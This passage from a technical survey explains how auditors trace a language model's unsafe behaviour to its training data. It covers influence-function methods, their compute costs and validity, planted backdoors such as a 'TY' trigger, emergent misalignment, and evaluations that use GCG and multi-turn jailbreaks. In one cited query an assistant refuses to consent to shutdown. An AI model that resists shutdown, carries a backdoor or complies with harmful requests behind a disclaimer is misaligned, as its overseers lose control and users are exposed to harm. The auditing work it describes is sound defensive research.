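The direct way to choose the damping is to test which value gives the highest LDS, but this requires retraining the model many times. Wang and colleagues instead calculate it from the training schedule. They set the damping to 1/(learning rate × number of steps), because gradient descent has little time to converge in directions with curvature below about that value. For one stage of their MNIST network, 640 steps at an effective learning rate of 0.3 give 1/192, or about 0.0052. Large language models usually train with optimisers that scale each parameter's steps differently, so for them this formula is at best a rough guide.

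Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested many damping values on image generators and found that any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well for EK-FAC. TRAK, an attribution method that compresses gradients with random projections, was more sensitive to the damping value.

Bao and colleagues traced facts stated by a fine-tuned 560-million-parameter language model to the sentences that contained them. Their influence function found the right sentences more often than gradient similarity did when the damping was 0.000001 or less. At 0.0001, the two methods did about equally well.

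Very small damping can let a single direction dominate the scores. EK-FAC estimates its eigenvalues from a sample, so a direction barely represented in that sample can get an eigenvalue close to zero, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies that direction's contribution.

A reasonable starting value for the damping is a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. The auditor can then repeat the scoring with values 100 times larger and 100 times smaller, and with one very large value shared by all layers, which reproduces the gradient-similarity ranking. This takes little extra compute, because each setting only changes the query vector and all of them can use the same training gradients. If the same documents rank highest at every setting, the choice of damping hardly matters for that query, and neither does the curvature term. If the lists differ, the auditor can use a positive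 control to find which setting ranks the planted documents highest. The auditor should choose the damping on the control before looking at the real query, since otherwise it is easy to pick whichever value produces the most interesting documents.

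## Computing influence scores at scale and checking them

EK-FAC makes the inverse Hessian practical to approximate, which leaves the training gradients as the part of an influence analysis that takes the most compute. The auditor needs a gradient for every document that might be responsible, and then evidence that the resulting ranking is reliable.

### The pipeline and its costs

The table lists the steps in order. To precondition a gradient is to multiply it by the inverse of the damped curvature matrix.

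| Step | How often | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the curvature factors | Once per model | About two gradient passes over a sample of training data, plus the time to find the eigenvectors |
| Precondition the query gradient | Once per query | One gradient and four matrix multiplications per layer |
| Obtain the training gradients | Once per batch of queries, or only once if the auditor stores them | A gradient pass over every candidate document |
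| Score | Once per query and candidate | One dot product |
| Inspect | Once per query | Staff time to read the top documents |

Grosse and colleagues ran these steps on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and an answer, and the query gradient showed which parameter changes would make that answer more likely. They computed influence only through the MLP layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated all other parameters, including attention, as fixed. This takes less memory but can miss documents that influence the answer through the attention layers.

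Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. Running a model forward and backward takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a scan of that size on the 52-billion-parameter model needs roughly 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one current GPU would need about 1,100 hours, or $3,300 at section 3's assumed price of $3 an hour. Grosse and colleagues estimate that covering the whole pretraining corpus would cost millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would have to repeat the scan for every query.

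They tried two ways around this. One was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores documents by the words they share with the query, weighting rare words more heavily. Keeping the top 10,000 sequences cuts the scan to a thousandth of its size, or about one GPU-hour per query. But the filter removes documents that share no words with the query, and finding those documents is the strongest reason to use curvature (see section 2).

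The other way was to scan unfiltered text for many queries at once. Training gradients don't depend on the query, so one scan can cover all the queries whose preconditioned gradients fit in memory. Each query gradient is as large as the part of the model under study, but Grosse and colleagues found that they could store it as a product of two thin matrices of rank 32 with negligible error, which lets hundreds fit. If 300 queries share a $3,300 scan, each costs $11, whereas a single query would cost the full $3,300. An auditor should therefore collect the queries before starting the scan.

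Grosse and colleagues checked the scores' accuracy by comparing them with the narrower effect from section 1, in which the parameters stay near their current values. EK-FAC matched this effect about as well as LiSSA on several small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, and both did better than gradient similarity.

### Reading the top documents

In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news article about a government with "no right to continue existing". Analyzing a smaller model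 from the same family would have saved most of the compute, but the results would have been a poor guide to the larger model.

Individual scores were small. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Across eight queries on the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and scores above 0.1 (an increase of about 11%) were rare. An auditor usually won't find a single document behind a behaviour learned in pretraining, and it is more realistic to look for a theme that runs through the highest-scoring documents.

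Grosse and colleagues also split each score by token to show which parts of a sequence mattered. The highlight falls on the token before the one the model learns to predict, so a passage on the first American president may have "President" highlighted instead of "George". When nearly all of a sequence's influence fell on one or two tokens, the sequence often looked irrelevant. They marked such sequences as spurious and usually showed the next-ranked sequence instead. They do not know whether these cases are errors or real influence. A safety auditor should read these sequences too, because a backdoor trigger may be only one or two tokens long.

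The answers about shutdown came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, but the analysis covered pretrained models. The scores can therefore help explain why the model could produce such an answer before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant chose it.

Inspection is a substantial cost. Reading 512 tokens takes about two minutes, so reading 20 documents for each of 50 queries takes 33 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs as much as the GPU time for the 10-million-sequence scan.

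### Recomputing gradients or storing them

Auditors rarely know all their queries in advance, because what they read suggests new ones. If they stored the training gradients, they could run new queries without another scan. But one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at two bytes per number, and 2.2 million of them would fill about 31 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues decided against storing gradients because loading full gradients from disk is slower than computing them again.

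LoGRA and TrackStar, two earlier methods, store compressed gradients. Each layer's gradient is a matrix with one entry per weight, and both methods shrink it by multiplying it on each side by a random matrix. A 768 by 3,072 matrix might become 96 by 384, which has 1/64 as many entries. Dot products between the small matrices approximate those between the originals. Keeping more entries gives better scores but takes more disk space and enlarges the curvature matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of entries kept.

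*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses both further. The method, short for low-rank influence functions, stores each small gradient matrix as a product of thinner ones. At rank 1, the 96 by 384 matrix becomes one column of 96 numbers and one row of 384, which reduces 36,864 numbers to 480. A single token's gradient already has this form, and a document's gradient is the sum over its tokens. The token gradients in a document tend to point in related directions, so one product can capture a good part of the sum. Rank 1 kept only 30% to 38% of the gradient's squared size on GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, but 55% to 74% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

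LoRIF also truncates the curvature, measuring it only in the directions where the training gradients are largest and treating all others as flat apart from the damping. Section 1's valley, with curvature 100 along a and 1 along b, shows why this can work. With damping of 1, the full method gives training example A a score of 10/101, or about 0.1, and B a score of 1/2. If the method measures only the steep direction, A's score stays the same and B's rises to 1. B still ranks first, because the ranking depends mostly on shrinking A's large gradient.

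This does not contradict the finding by Wang and colleagues in section 4 that directions of low curvature mattered most. Their scores got worse when they discarded those directions altogether, whereas LoRIF keeps them in the score but does not measure how flat each one is.

### Speed, quality and the effect of removing curvature

Li and colleagues timed 1,000 queries against about 233,000 training sequences on GPT2-small. LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. Rank-1 storage cut this to 11 seconds, and truncating the curvature as well cut it to 7.

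That thirtyfold gain is for a fixed projection size, and it comes with a loss of quality. At this size, LoGRA had an LDS of 0.31, while rank-1 storage had only 0.19, even with untruncated curvature. LoRIF can make up the loss with a larger projection, but this reduces the speed gain. The table shows the main results for a batch of 487 queries, with margins of error of about 0.01 on the LDS.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
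|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF without low-rank storage | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB | 1,548 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGRA, smaller projection | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
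| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

At about equal quality, then, rank-1 LoRIF is roughly twice as fast as LoGRA and needs about a ninth of the storage.

The gradient-similarity row is the most useful one for deciding whether to include curvature. This method used projected gradients of the same size as LoGRA's but left out the curvature. That lowered the LDS from 0.31 to 0.06 and saved about one second per batch, plus 13 minutes of preparation. Once the gradients are computed and stored, curvature adds very little time.

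Two things limit this result. The baseline was a plain dot product, which favours documents with large gradients, and a cosine would correct for that at almost no cost. The test also concerned ordinary encyclopedia text, and a method that predicts losses on such text may or may not find the source of a dangerous behaviour. (Li and colleagues call their curvature matrix a Gauss-Newton approximation. They build it from gradients on the labels in the data, so it is really the empirical Fisher matrix that section 4 warned about. The scores improved all the same.)

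EK-FAC had the highest LDS, but it may not need the full 20 hours. On the same model, LoGRA computed, compressed and stored all the training gradients in under 24 minutes. Twenty hours is about 50 times as long, which suggests that the EK-FAC run recomputed the training gradients for about every ten queries. Holding all 487 query gradients in memory, as Grosse and colleagues did with hundreds, might bring the time much closer to that of a single pass.

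### The 70-billion-parameter test

Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to Apertus-70B, an open language model, and the 3.8 million examples used for its supervised fine-tuning. Preparation took up to 200 hours on two GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,200, which an auditor with the weights and the fine-tuning data could afford.

Computing an LDS would have required retraining this model too many times, so the evaluation used a tail-patch score instead. This score measures how much more likely the queried answer becomes after the finished model is trained for one more step on the top-ranked examples for that query. LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGRA 0.18%, although LoRIF used less storage. On OLMo-3-7B, a smaller open model, LoRIF scored 0.99%, LoGRA 0.55%, gradient similarity 0.41% and representation similarity 0.14%.

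A tail-patch tests a single training step, so it favours the one-step view of gradient similarity from section 1 and is weak evidence of what remains once training settles. But the two measures agreed well on GPT2-small for every method except representation similarity. LoGRA's advantage over gradient similarity was much smaller on the 7-billion-parameter model than on GPT2-small, perhaps because the measure was different.

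A language model also rated how relevant each method's top example looked. On OLMo-3-7B, representation similarity scored 2.83 out of 5 and LoGRA scored 2.49, although LoGRA ranked higher on the tail-patch. So a document that looks like the source may have had little effect on the model.

In a safety case study on the same model, Li and colleagues searched for training examples that LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked first for many queries and that representation similarity missed. In one such example, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant notes the safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and writes it. This example ranked first for queries about verbal abuse, a negligence case and a troubled family. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and then comply. That would be a valuable finding in an audit, but they did not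 test it by removing the example and retraining. They were also looking for a striking case, and an example that ranks first for many different queries may simply have an unusual gradient.

### When stored gradients pay for themselves

The total cost of a method is F + nq, where F is the fixed cost, q the cost per query and n the number of queries. If method 1 has the higher fixed cost and the lower cost per query, it becomes cheaper once n exceeds

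n* = (F₁ − F₂) / (q₂ − q₁).

The same formula works for batches. On OLMo-3-7B, preparing the best LoRIF index took 72 hours, and each batch of 1,000 queries took another 0.13 hours. Recomputing the gradients takes about 68 hours per batch, judging by LoGRA's preparation time, nearly all of which was spent computing gradients. The break-even point is 72 / (68 − 0.13), or about 1.06 batches. Storing the index therefore saves time as soon as the auditor has a second round of questions, however few. For a single round, recomputing is slightly faster and saves 647 GiB of disk space.

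For an audit with 50 queries, LoRIF's better scores and smaller index are stronger reasons to choose it over LoGRA than its speed. LoRIF took four more hours to prepare and saved 312 seconds per batch of 1,000 queries, so it breaks even after 46 batches, or 46,000 queries. For the best configuration on the 70-billion-parameter model, it breaks even after 295,000 queries.

### Sampling nearby parameters instead of inverting

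Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian. Their method varies the parameters near their trained values and records the loss on a training example and the loss on the query. The score is the covariance of the two losses, so the example has a positive influence on the query if the losses tend to rise and fall together. Kreer and colleagues add a minus sign to the covariance because they measure the change in loss.

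Each move combines a step towards lower training loss, a pull back towards the trained parameters and some random noise. The parameters move further in flat directions than in steep ones, so the spread of the samples reflects the curvature without the need to compute it. If the loss in the valley from section 1 is the total training loss, the samples have a variance of 1/100 along a and 1 along b. Near the bottom, the loss on example A changes by 10a, the loss on B by b and the query loss by a + b. The covariance with the query loss is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 for A and 1 for B, the same as the inverse Hessian scores. The pull towards the trained parameters has the same effect as damping.

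On a small image network with about two million parameters, this method matched EK-FAC's LDS within the margin of error, and both beat gradient similarity, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. In a second test, on Pythia language models, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest model. That test had only 400 candidate sequences, too few to spread out the computation needed to fit EK-FAC. It also required separate scores for individual tokens, which sampling provides with no extra computation.

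The advantage disappears with a large corpus because every sample requires a forward pass over all the candidates and queries. The Pythia test used 2,000 samples. A forward pass takes a third as much compute as a gradient pass, so this is equivalent to about 670 gradient passes over the candidates, whereas EK-FAC needs one per batch of queries.

The samples must also represent the neighbourhood of the trained model, which is hard to verify, and the auditor has to choose the strength of the pull and a temperature that sets how much the training loss restrains the noise. These choices partly define what the score means. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) list the choice of settings as an open problem and give limits of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens. Within those limits, sampling looks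 most useful as a check on EK-FAC. An auditor could take EK-FAC's top 200 documents, add 200 random ones and see whether sampling separates the two groups. Because sampling does not share EK-FAC's simplifications, agreement would be some evidence that EK-FAC had picked out influential documents.

### The dispute over fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested influence scores by removing one training example at a time, continuing training from the finished model, and comparing the change in a test loss with the predicted change.

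On the Iris data set of 150 flowers, a tiny network gave a rank correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations. On the MNIST digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much larger image network. With the small digit network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

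Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the reported fragility to the way researchers validate the scores. When they removed one digit from MNIST and continued training, for example, the test loss fluctuated, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. If so, the difference between the two runs reflects more than the missing digit. They also object to rank correlation, because it can be high when the predicted values are badly wrong. This objection matters less to an auditor who only needs to know which documents to read first.

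The reply seems right about Iris, but it does not show that the method works on larger networks. Epifano and colleagues also found that the correlation fell sharply with network size on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They conclude that flawed tests are no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, but an auditor can't treat such tests as evidence of accuracy either.

Both papers found that the retraining experiment itself becomes unreliable on large data sets. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, Basu and colleagues measured correlations below 0.15. But when they trained for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of a single image. Each example has a weight of about 0.007 in Iris and 0.00002 in MNIST, and far less in a pretraining corpus. Basu and colleagues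 suggest removing groups of examples instead.

Testing the effect of single removals reliably takes many training runs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-small on 1,024 sequences, leaving out one of 50 randomly chosen sequences at a time. They repeated everything with 50 seeds to average out the randomness of training, which took 2,550 runs. The average rank correlation between influence scores and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Influence scores therefore do help predict the effects of removal, but much less accurately than early results on tiny networks suggested.

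### The question that the scores answer

Barez and colleagues note that researchers turned to the account of the scores in section 1 because the original influence function performs poorly in practice. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* makes that account precise by defining the proximal Bregman response as the parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

(average change in the model's outputs) + ε × (loss on the chosen example) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the present parameters).

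A Bregman divergence measures the change in outputs. For a language model, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. Because this divergence compares the new outputs with the model's present ones rather than with the correct answers, the present parameters already minimize the objective when ε is zero, even though training stopped early.

Suppose a model's only parameter is its output, now 0, and an example has a target of 4. With half the squared error as the loss and no damping, giving the example extra weight ε changes the output by 4ε/(1 + ε), while the influence function predicts a change of 4ε. The prediction is close at ε = 0.01, where the output changes by 0.0396 and the predicted change is 0.04, but at ε = 1 the output changes by 2 and the predicted change is 4. The gap at ε = 1 is the problem described in section 1 for large groups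 of documents.

Influence scores matched this response well across the networks tested in the paper, which supports the calculation. But an auditor cannot conclude from a high score that a model trained without the document would lack the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues expect the response to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, so a document that helped the model acquire a skill early on might get a low score.

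Auditors need to know what influence scores were validated against. Grosse and colleagues used the proximal Bregman response, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) does the same for groups of examples. Good agreement with that reference shows that the approximation is accurate, but only retraining tests a claim about what caused a behaviour.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a learner's behaviour affects the data it receives later, as in reinforcement learning, changing one example can change all the data that follow. Scores computed from a fixed record of the training data don't account for this. If a model learned to cheat on one task and then produced thousands of transcripts of cheating, the scores could point to the later transcripts and miss the one that started the cheating.

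### One training run among many

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict how a document changes the whole range of possible outcomes. In a small regression task, removing one example changed the average prediction most, but removing a different one changed the spread of predictions most. Without this second example, the models disagreed much more, though their average prediction changed only modestly.

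An average can hide a safety problem in the same way. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 5% of prompts regardless of the random seed. If one document is removed from the training data, half the training runs produce a model that never gives dangerous answers, and the other half produce one that gives them to 10% of prompts. The average is still 5%, so a method that predicts averages would give the document a score of zero.

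The same paper offers some theoretical support for influence functions. Unrolled differentiation tracks the effect of an example through every training step, and tends to be more accurate but needs more compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of unrolled differentiation after long training, even when the loss is not convex.

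The scores can still depend on the training run. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. If a document ranks high for one seed and low for another, the ranking reflects that model more than the document. This may be acceptable when the audit concerns one finished model, but it is a serious problem if the developer plans to remove the document and retrain.

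### A checklist for influence scores

An auditor who receives influence scores, or produces them, should ask for the following checks before relying on them.

1. Positive control: fine-tune a copy of the model on its usual data plus a few dozen planted documents, then query the behaviour they cause. The planted documents should share few words with the query, or a text search would find them too. Check that they rank above the point where reviewers will stop reading.

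2. Cheap baseline: score the same candidates with a text search, representation similarity and gradient similarity, using both the dot product and the cosine. Choose between the methods by how high they rank the planted documents, since documents that merely look relevant can mislead reviewers. If a baseline does as well as the influence function, use the baseline.

3. Damping sweep: repeat the scoring across the range of damping values in section 4, and report how many of the top 20 documents stay there.

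4. Second seed: repeat the fine-tuning with a different data order and compare the top documents. Nobody will pretrain a frontier model twice for this purpose. For pretraining data, the auditor can refit the curvature on a new sample and score a neighbouring checkpoint, although this covers only part of the randomness.

5. Removal and retraining: fine-tune one copy on all the data, one without the top-ranked documents and one without the same number of random documents. Use at least three seeds for each, or nine runs in total, and measure how often the behaviour occurs. If its rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two groups of three runs has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a drop of less than 5 points could easily be chance. When the full model is too expensive to fine-tune nine times, a smaller one can show whether the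 method works at all, but the documents that matter for it may not be the ones that matter for the larger model.

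## Tracing unsafe behaviour to training data, with and without curvature

An auditor who has the training data can ask which examples taught the model to give a particular bad answer. Researchers mostly study this question on fine-tuning sets of a few hundred to a few thousand examples, because they can easily plant bad examples in a set that small and retrain without them. In several of these experiments, they also score the same examples with and without curvature.

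### An early result against influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of benign ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each mixture. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then gave each fine-tuned model new harmful requests and used four methods to estimate which training example most influenced each answer. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example was one of the 20 harmful ones. DataInf is a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian, and LiSSA is the solver from section 4.

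| Method | 20 harmful of 40 | 20 harmful of 80 | 20 harmful of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Random guess | 50% | 25% | 8% |

In the last column, the first three methods did worse than guessing, so something was pushing benign examples to the top. For a query about insider trading, LiSSA and gradient similarity both returned an explanation of linear regression. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives a likely reason. Short answers tend to have longer gradients, which a dot product favours, so a few benign examples with long gradients could rank first for almost every query.

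Representation similarity was also less reliable than it appears in the table. On a second model, Mistral-7B, where 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, the method's top pick was harmful 96% of the time, but only 16% of its top 20 picks were harmful.

LiSSA, which uses curvature, and gradient similarity, which does not, gave almost the same results in five of the six settings across the two models. The 2024 paper explains this with a theorem. If the Hessian's rank is far below the number of parameters, damping makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves only gradient similarity. But low rank is not enough, because a Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero has rank 1, and with damping of 1 its inverse still shrinks gradients along that direction by a factor of 101 relative to all others. The theorem's conclusion holds only if the damping is well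 above every eigenvalue. Either heavy damping or a solver that stopped too early (section 4) would explain the matching results. In either case, the experiment is evidence against dot products of gradients but provides little evidence about curvature.

### Does the ground truth reward resemblance?

These tests count an example as correct if it belongs to the same category as the query. Representation similarity measures resemblance, so it does well on a test of resemblance whether or not the examples it picks affected the model. A content filter with no access to the model could also get a perfect score.

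I think the objection is only partly right, because the harmful examples did cause the behaviour as a group. Llama-2-7B complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of benign and harmful examples. A method that attributes the behaviour to a benign example about linear regression is therefore mistaken. But the labels do not show which of the 20 harmful examples mattered most, and an auditor who wants to know that needs a different test.

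In one experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method picked. They used three data sets whose examples fall into known classes, such as types of arithmetic problem, and the examples picked by representation similarity gave the best accuracy on two of them. This shows that examples of the right class help a model learn that class, but the experiment didn't test which examples make a model harmful.

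A method can separate bad training examples from good ones perfectly and still not rank the most harmful ones first. Suppose five bad examples raise the rate of bad answers by 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points, their effects add up, and five good examples have no effect. One method ranks all the bad examples above the good ones but puts the two with no effect first. Its AUC is 1, but removing its top two picks doesn't change the rate. Another method puts the 6-point and 3-point examples first and scatters the other three among the good ones, for an AUC of 0.64. Removing its top two picks lowers the rate by 9 points.

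Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning data to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to advocate harm to humans. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on half good and half bad advice, then tried to find the bad half. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, did this with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest left the retrained models slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which method was better, although the difference was small enough that they were still a fair guide to what to remove.

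### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduced a method called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. It describes each example with two vectors from one layer of the model:

1. the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request;
2. the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how they would have to change to make the answer more likely.

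RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the query. It takes the gradient over activations instead of parameters, so each example takes up only 14 KB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The researchers planted three kinds of bad data in fine-tuning sets: 250 harmful examples among 5,000, 250 backdoored examples among 5,000, and 100 false statements (such as that the symbol for silver is Na) among 1,000. The table shows the share of each method's top 100 examples that were planted, on Llama-2-7B. LESS adjusts the training gradients with statistics from the optimiser, then compares gradients by cosine similarity, without using a Hessian.

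| Method | Harmful data | Backdoor | False statements about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.6% | 5.3% | 34.7% |
| TracIn (dot product) | 11.3% | 6.5% | 36.7% |
| LESS (cosine) | 42.5% | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Random guess | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Curvature did not help here, as the influence function was no better than TracIn in any column. How the methods treated gradient length mattered much more. LESS, which uses the cosine, found almost four times as many harmful examples as TracIn, which uses the dot product, but only half as many false statements. An auditor should therefore try both.

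In the backdoor test, the trigger was the prefix "TY", which changed the sentiment of the answer. Clean and poisoned examples were otherwise very similar, and the gradient methods did little better than guessing. RepT's score was nearly perfect, but every query contained the trigger. An auditor with such a query could search the training data for its unusual strings and would find "TY" in all 250 poisoned examples. RepT would be more valuable for triggers that a string search cannot find, such as a topic or a writing style, but the researchers did not test any. They also did not retrain the model without the examples RepT found.

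On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours, LESS took 0.56 hours and the influence function took 20.11 hours. On a 70-billion-parameter model, RepT and LESS both took about five hours, and the influence function ran out of memory. LESS therefore provides most of RepT's time savings over influence functions, except when a model is fine-tuned without LoRA. When all seven billion parameters were trained, LESS took 140 hours and RepT took 0.43 hours.

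### Concept Influence

An influence query built from a single answer can find training examples that share the answer's incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function pointed to training examples on topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

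Concept Influence changes the query. The auditor first finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "evil". The query gradient measures which parameter changes would make the answer activate that direction more strongly. The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC, stays the same. For the revenge question, the leading topics became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

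The same paper derives two much faster methods by simplifying this score:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. This leaves the dot product of two parameter gradients.
2. Ignore how the parameters link the training example to the query. This leaves the dot product of the concept direction with the training example's gradient over activations.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is Projection Difference.
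4. Leave out the model's own answer. This is Vector Filter, which measures only how strongly the training example activates the concept.

Only the first step concerns curvature. The second discards much more, because it replaces a matrix that depends on both examples with the identity.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B with four fine-tuning sets, each half benign and half bad: extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the new model's answers were. Concept Influence did best on all four sets. The fast methods beat the ordinary influence function when the training data was close to the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. On the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like evil answers, Vector Filter sometimes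 failed to find the bad examples at all, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the influence function.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

These times exclude fitting the curvature, so the twentyfold speedup comes from avoiding parameter gradients. We can't tell from the experiment whether curvature helped with the mathematical mistakes, because none of the methods tested stopped after step 1. The results do show that a better query can improve an influence function with almost no extra computation.

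Vector Filter also did well on a more realistic task. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The harmful examples in this data were recognizable as harmful, so using gradients could add little.

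In one small experiment, researchers planted a backdoor trigger in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model and looked for internal features that appeared only afterward. They then traced those features to the training data without using the trigger, as an auditor would have to if the backdoor were unknown. With the best features, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, where 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. The experiment avoids the main weakness of the RepT test, but the model was tiny, and the method needs a copy of the model from before the poisoning.

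### SimpleLoRIF and SafeTulu

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleLoRIF, a method for screening an entire fine-tuning set for examples that weaken safety, including ones that look harmless. SimpleLoRIF keeps the compact gradient storage of LoRIF (section 5), drops the curvature, and computes gradients only in the last four transformer blocks. It processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning set, in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. That is about 8 GPU-hours, or $24 at section 3's assumed price. The cost was low partly because the gradients came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

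The researchers first tested the method on emergent misalignment, with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code. The queries were harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, so a text search would have helped little. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is too low to identify individual examples. The ground truth was again a label, and the researchers didn't retrain the models without the high-scoring code.

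They did retrain in their second experiment. They scored Tulu 3 against 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety data set, removed the highest-scoring 20% and called the remainder SafeTulu. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows how often it succeeded against models fine-tuned on different versions of the data, averaged over three training runs.

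| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by an earlier gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 22%, which is the relative change for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. The models kept most of their ability on other tasks.

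SafeTulu is a useful filter, but its scores are hard to interpret as evidence about individual examples. The filter removed 39% of a subset of jailbreak prompts, and one of the removed examples was a plain refusal of an illegal request. Training on that refusal seems unlikely to make a model less safe. The score may reflect the topic of the request, which refusals share with unsafe answers.

### Does a ranking need curvature?

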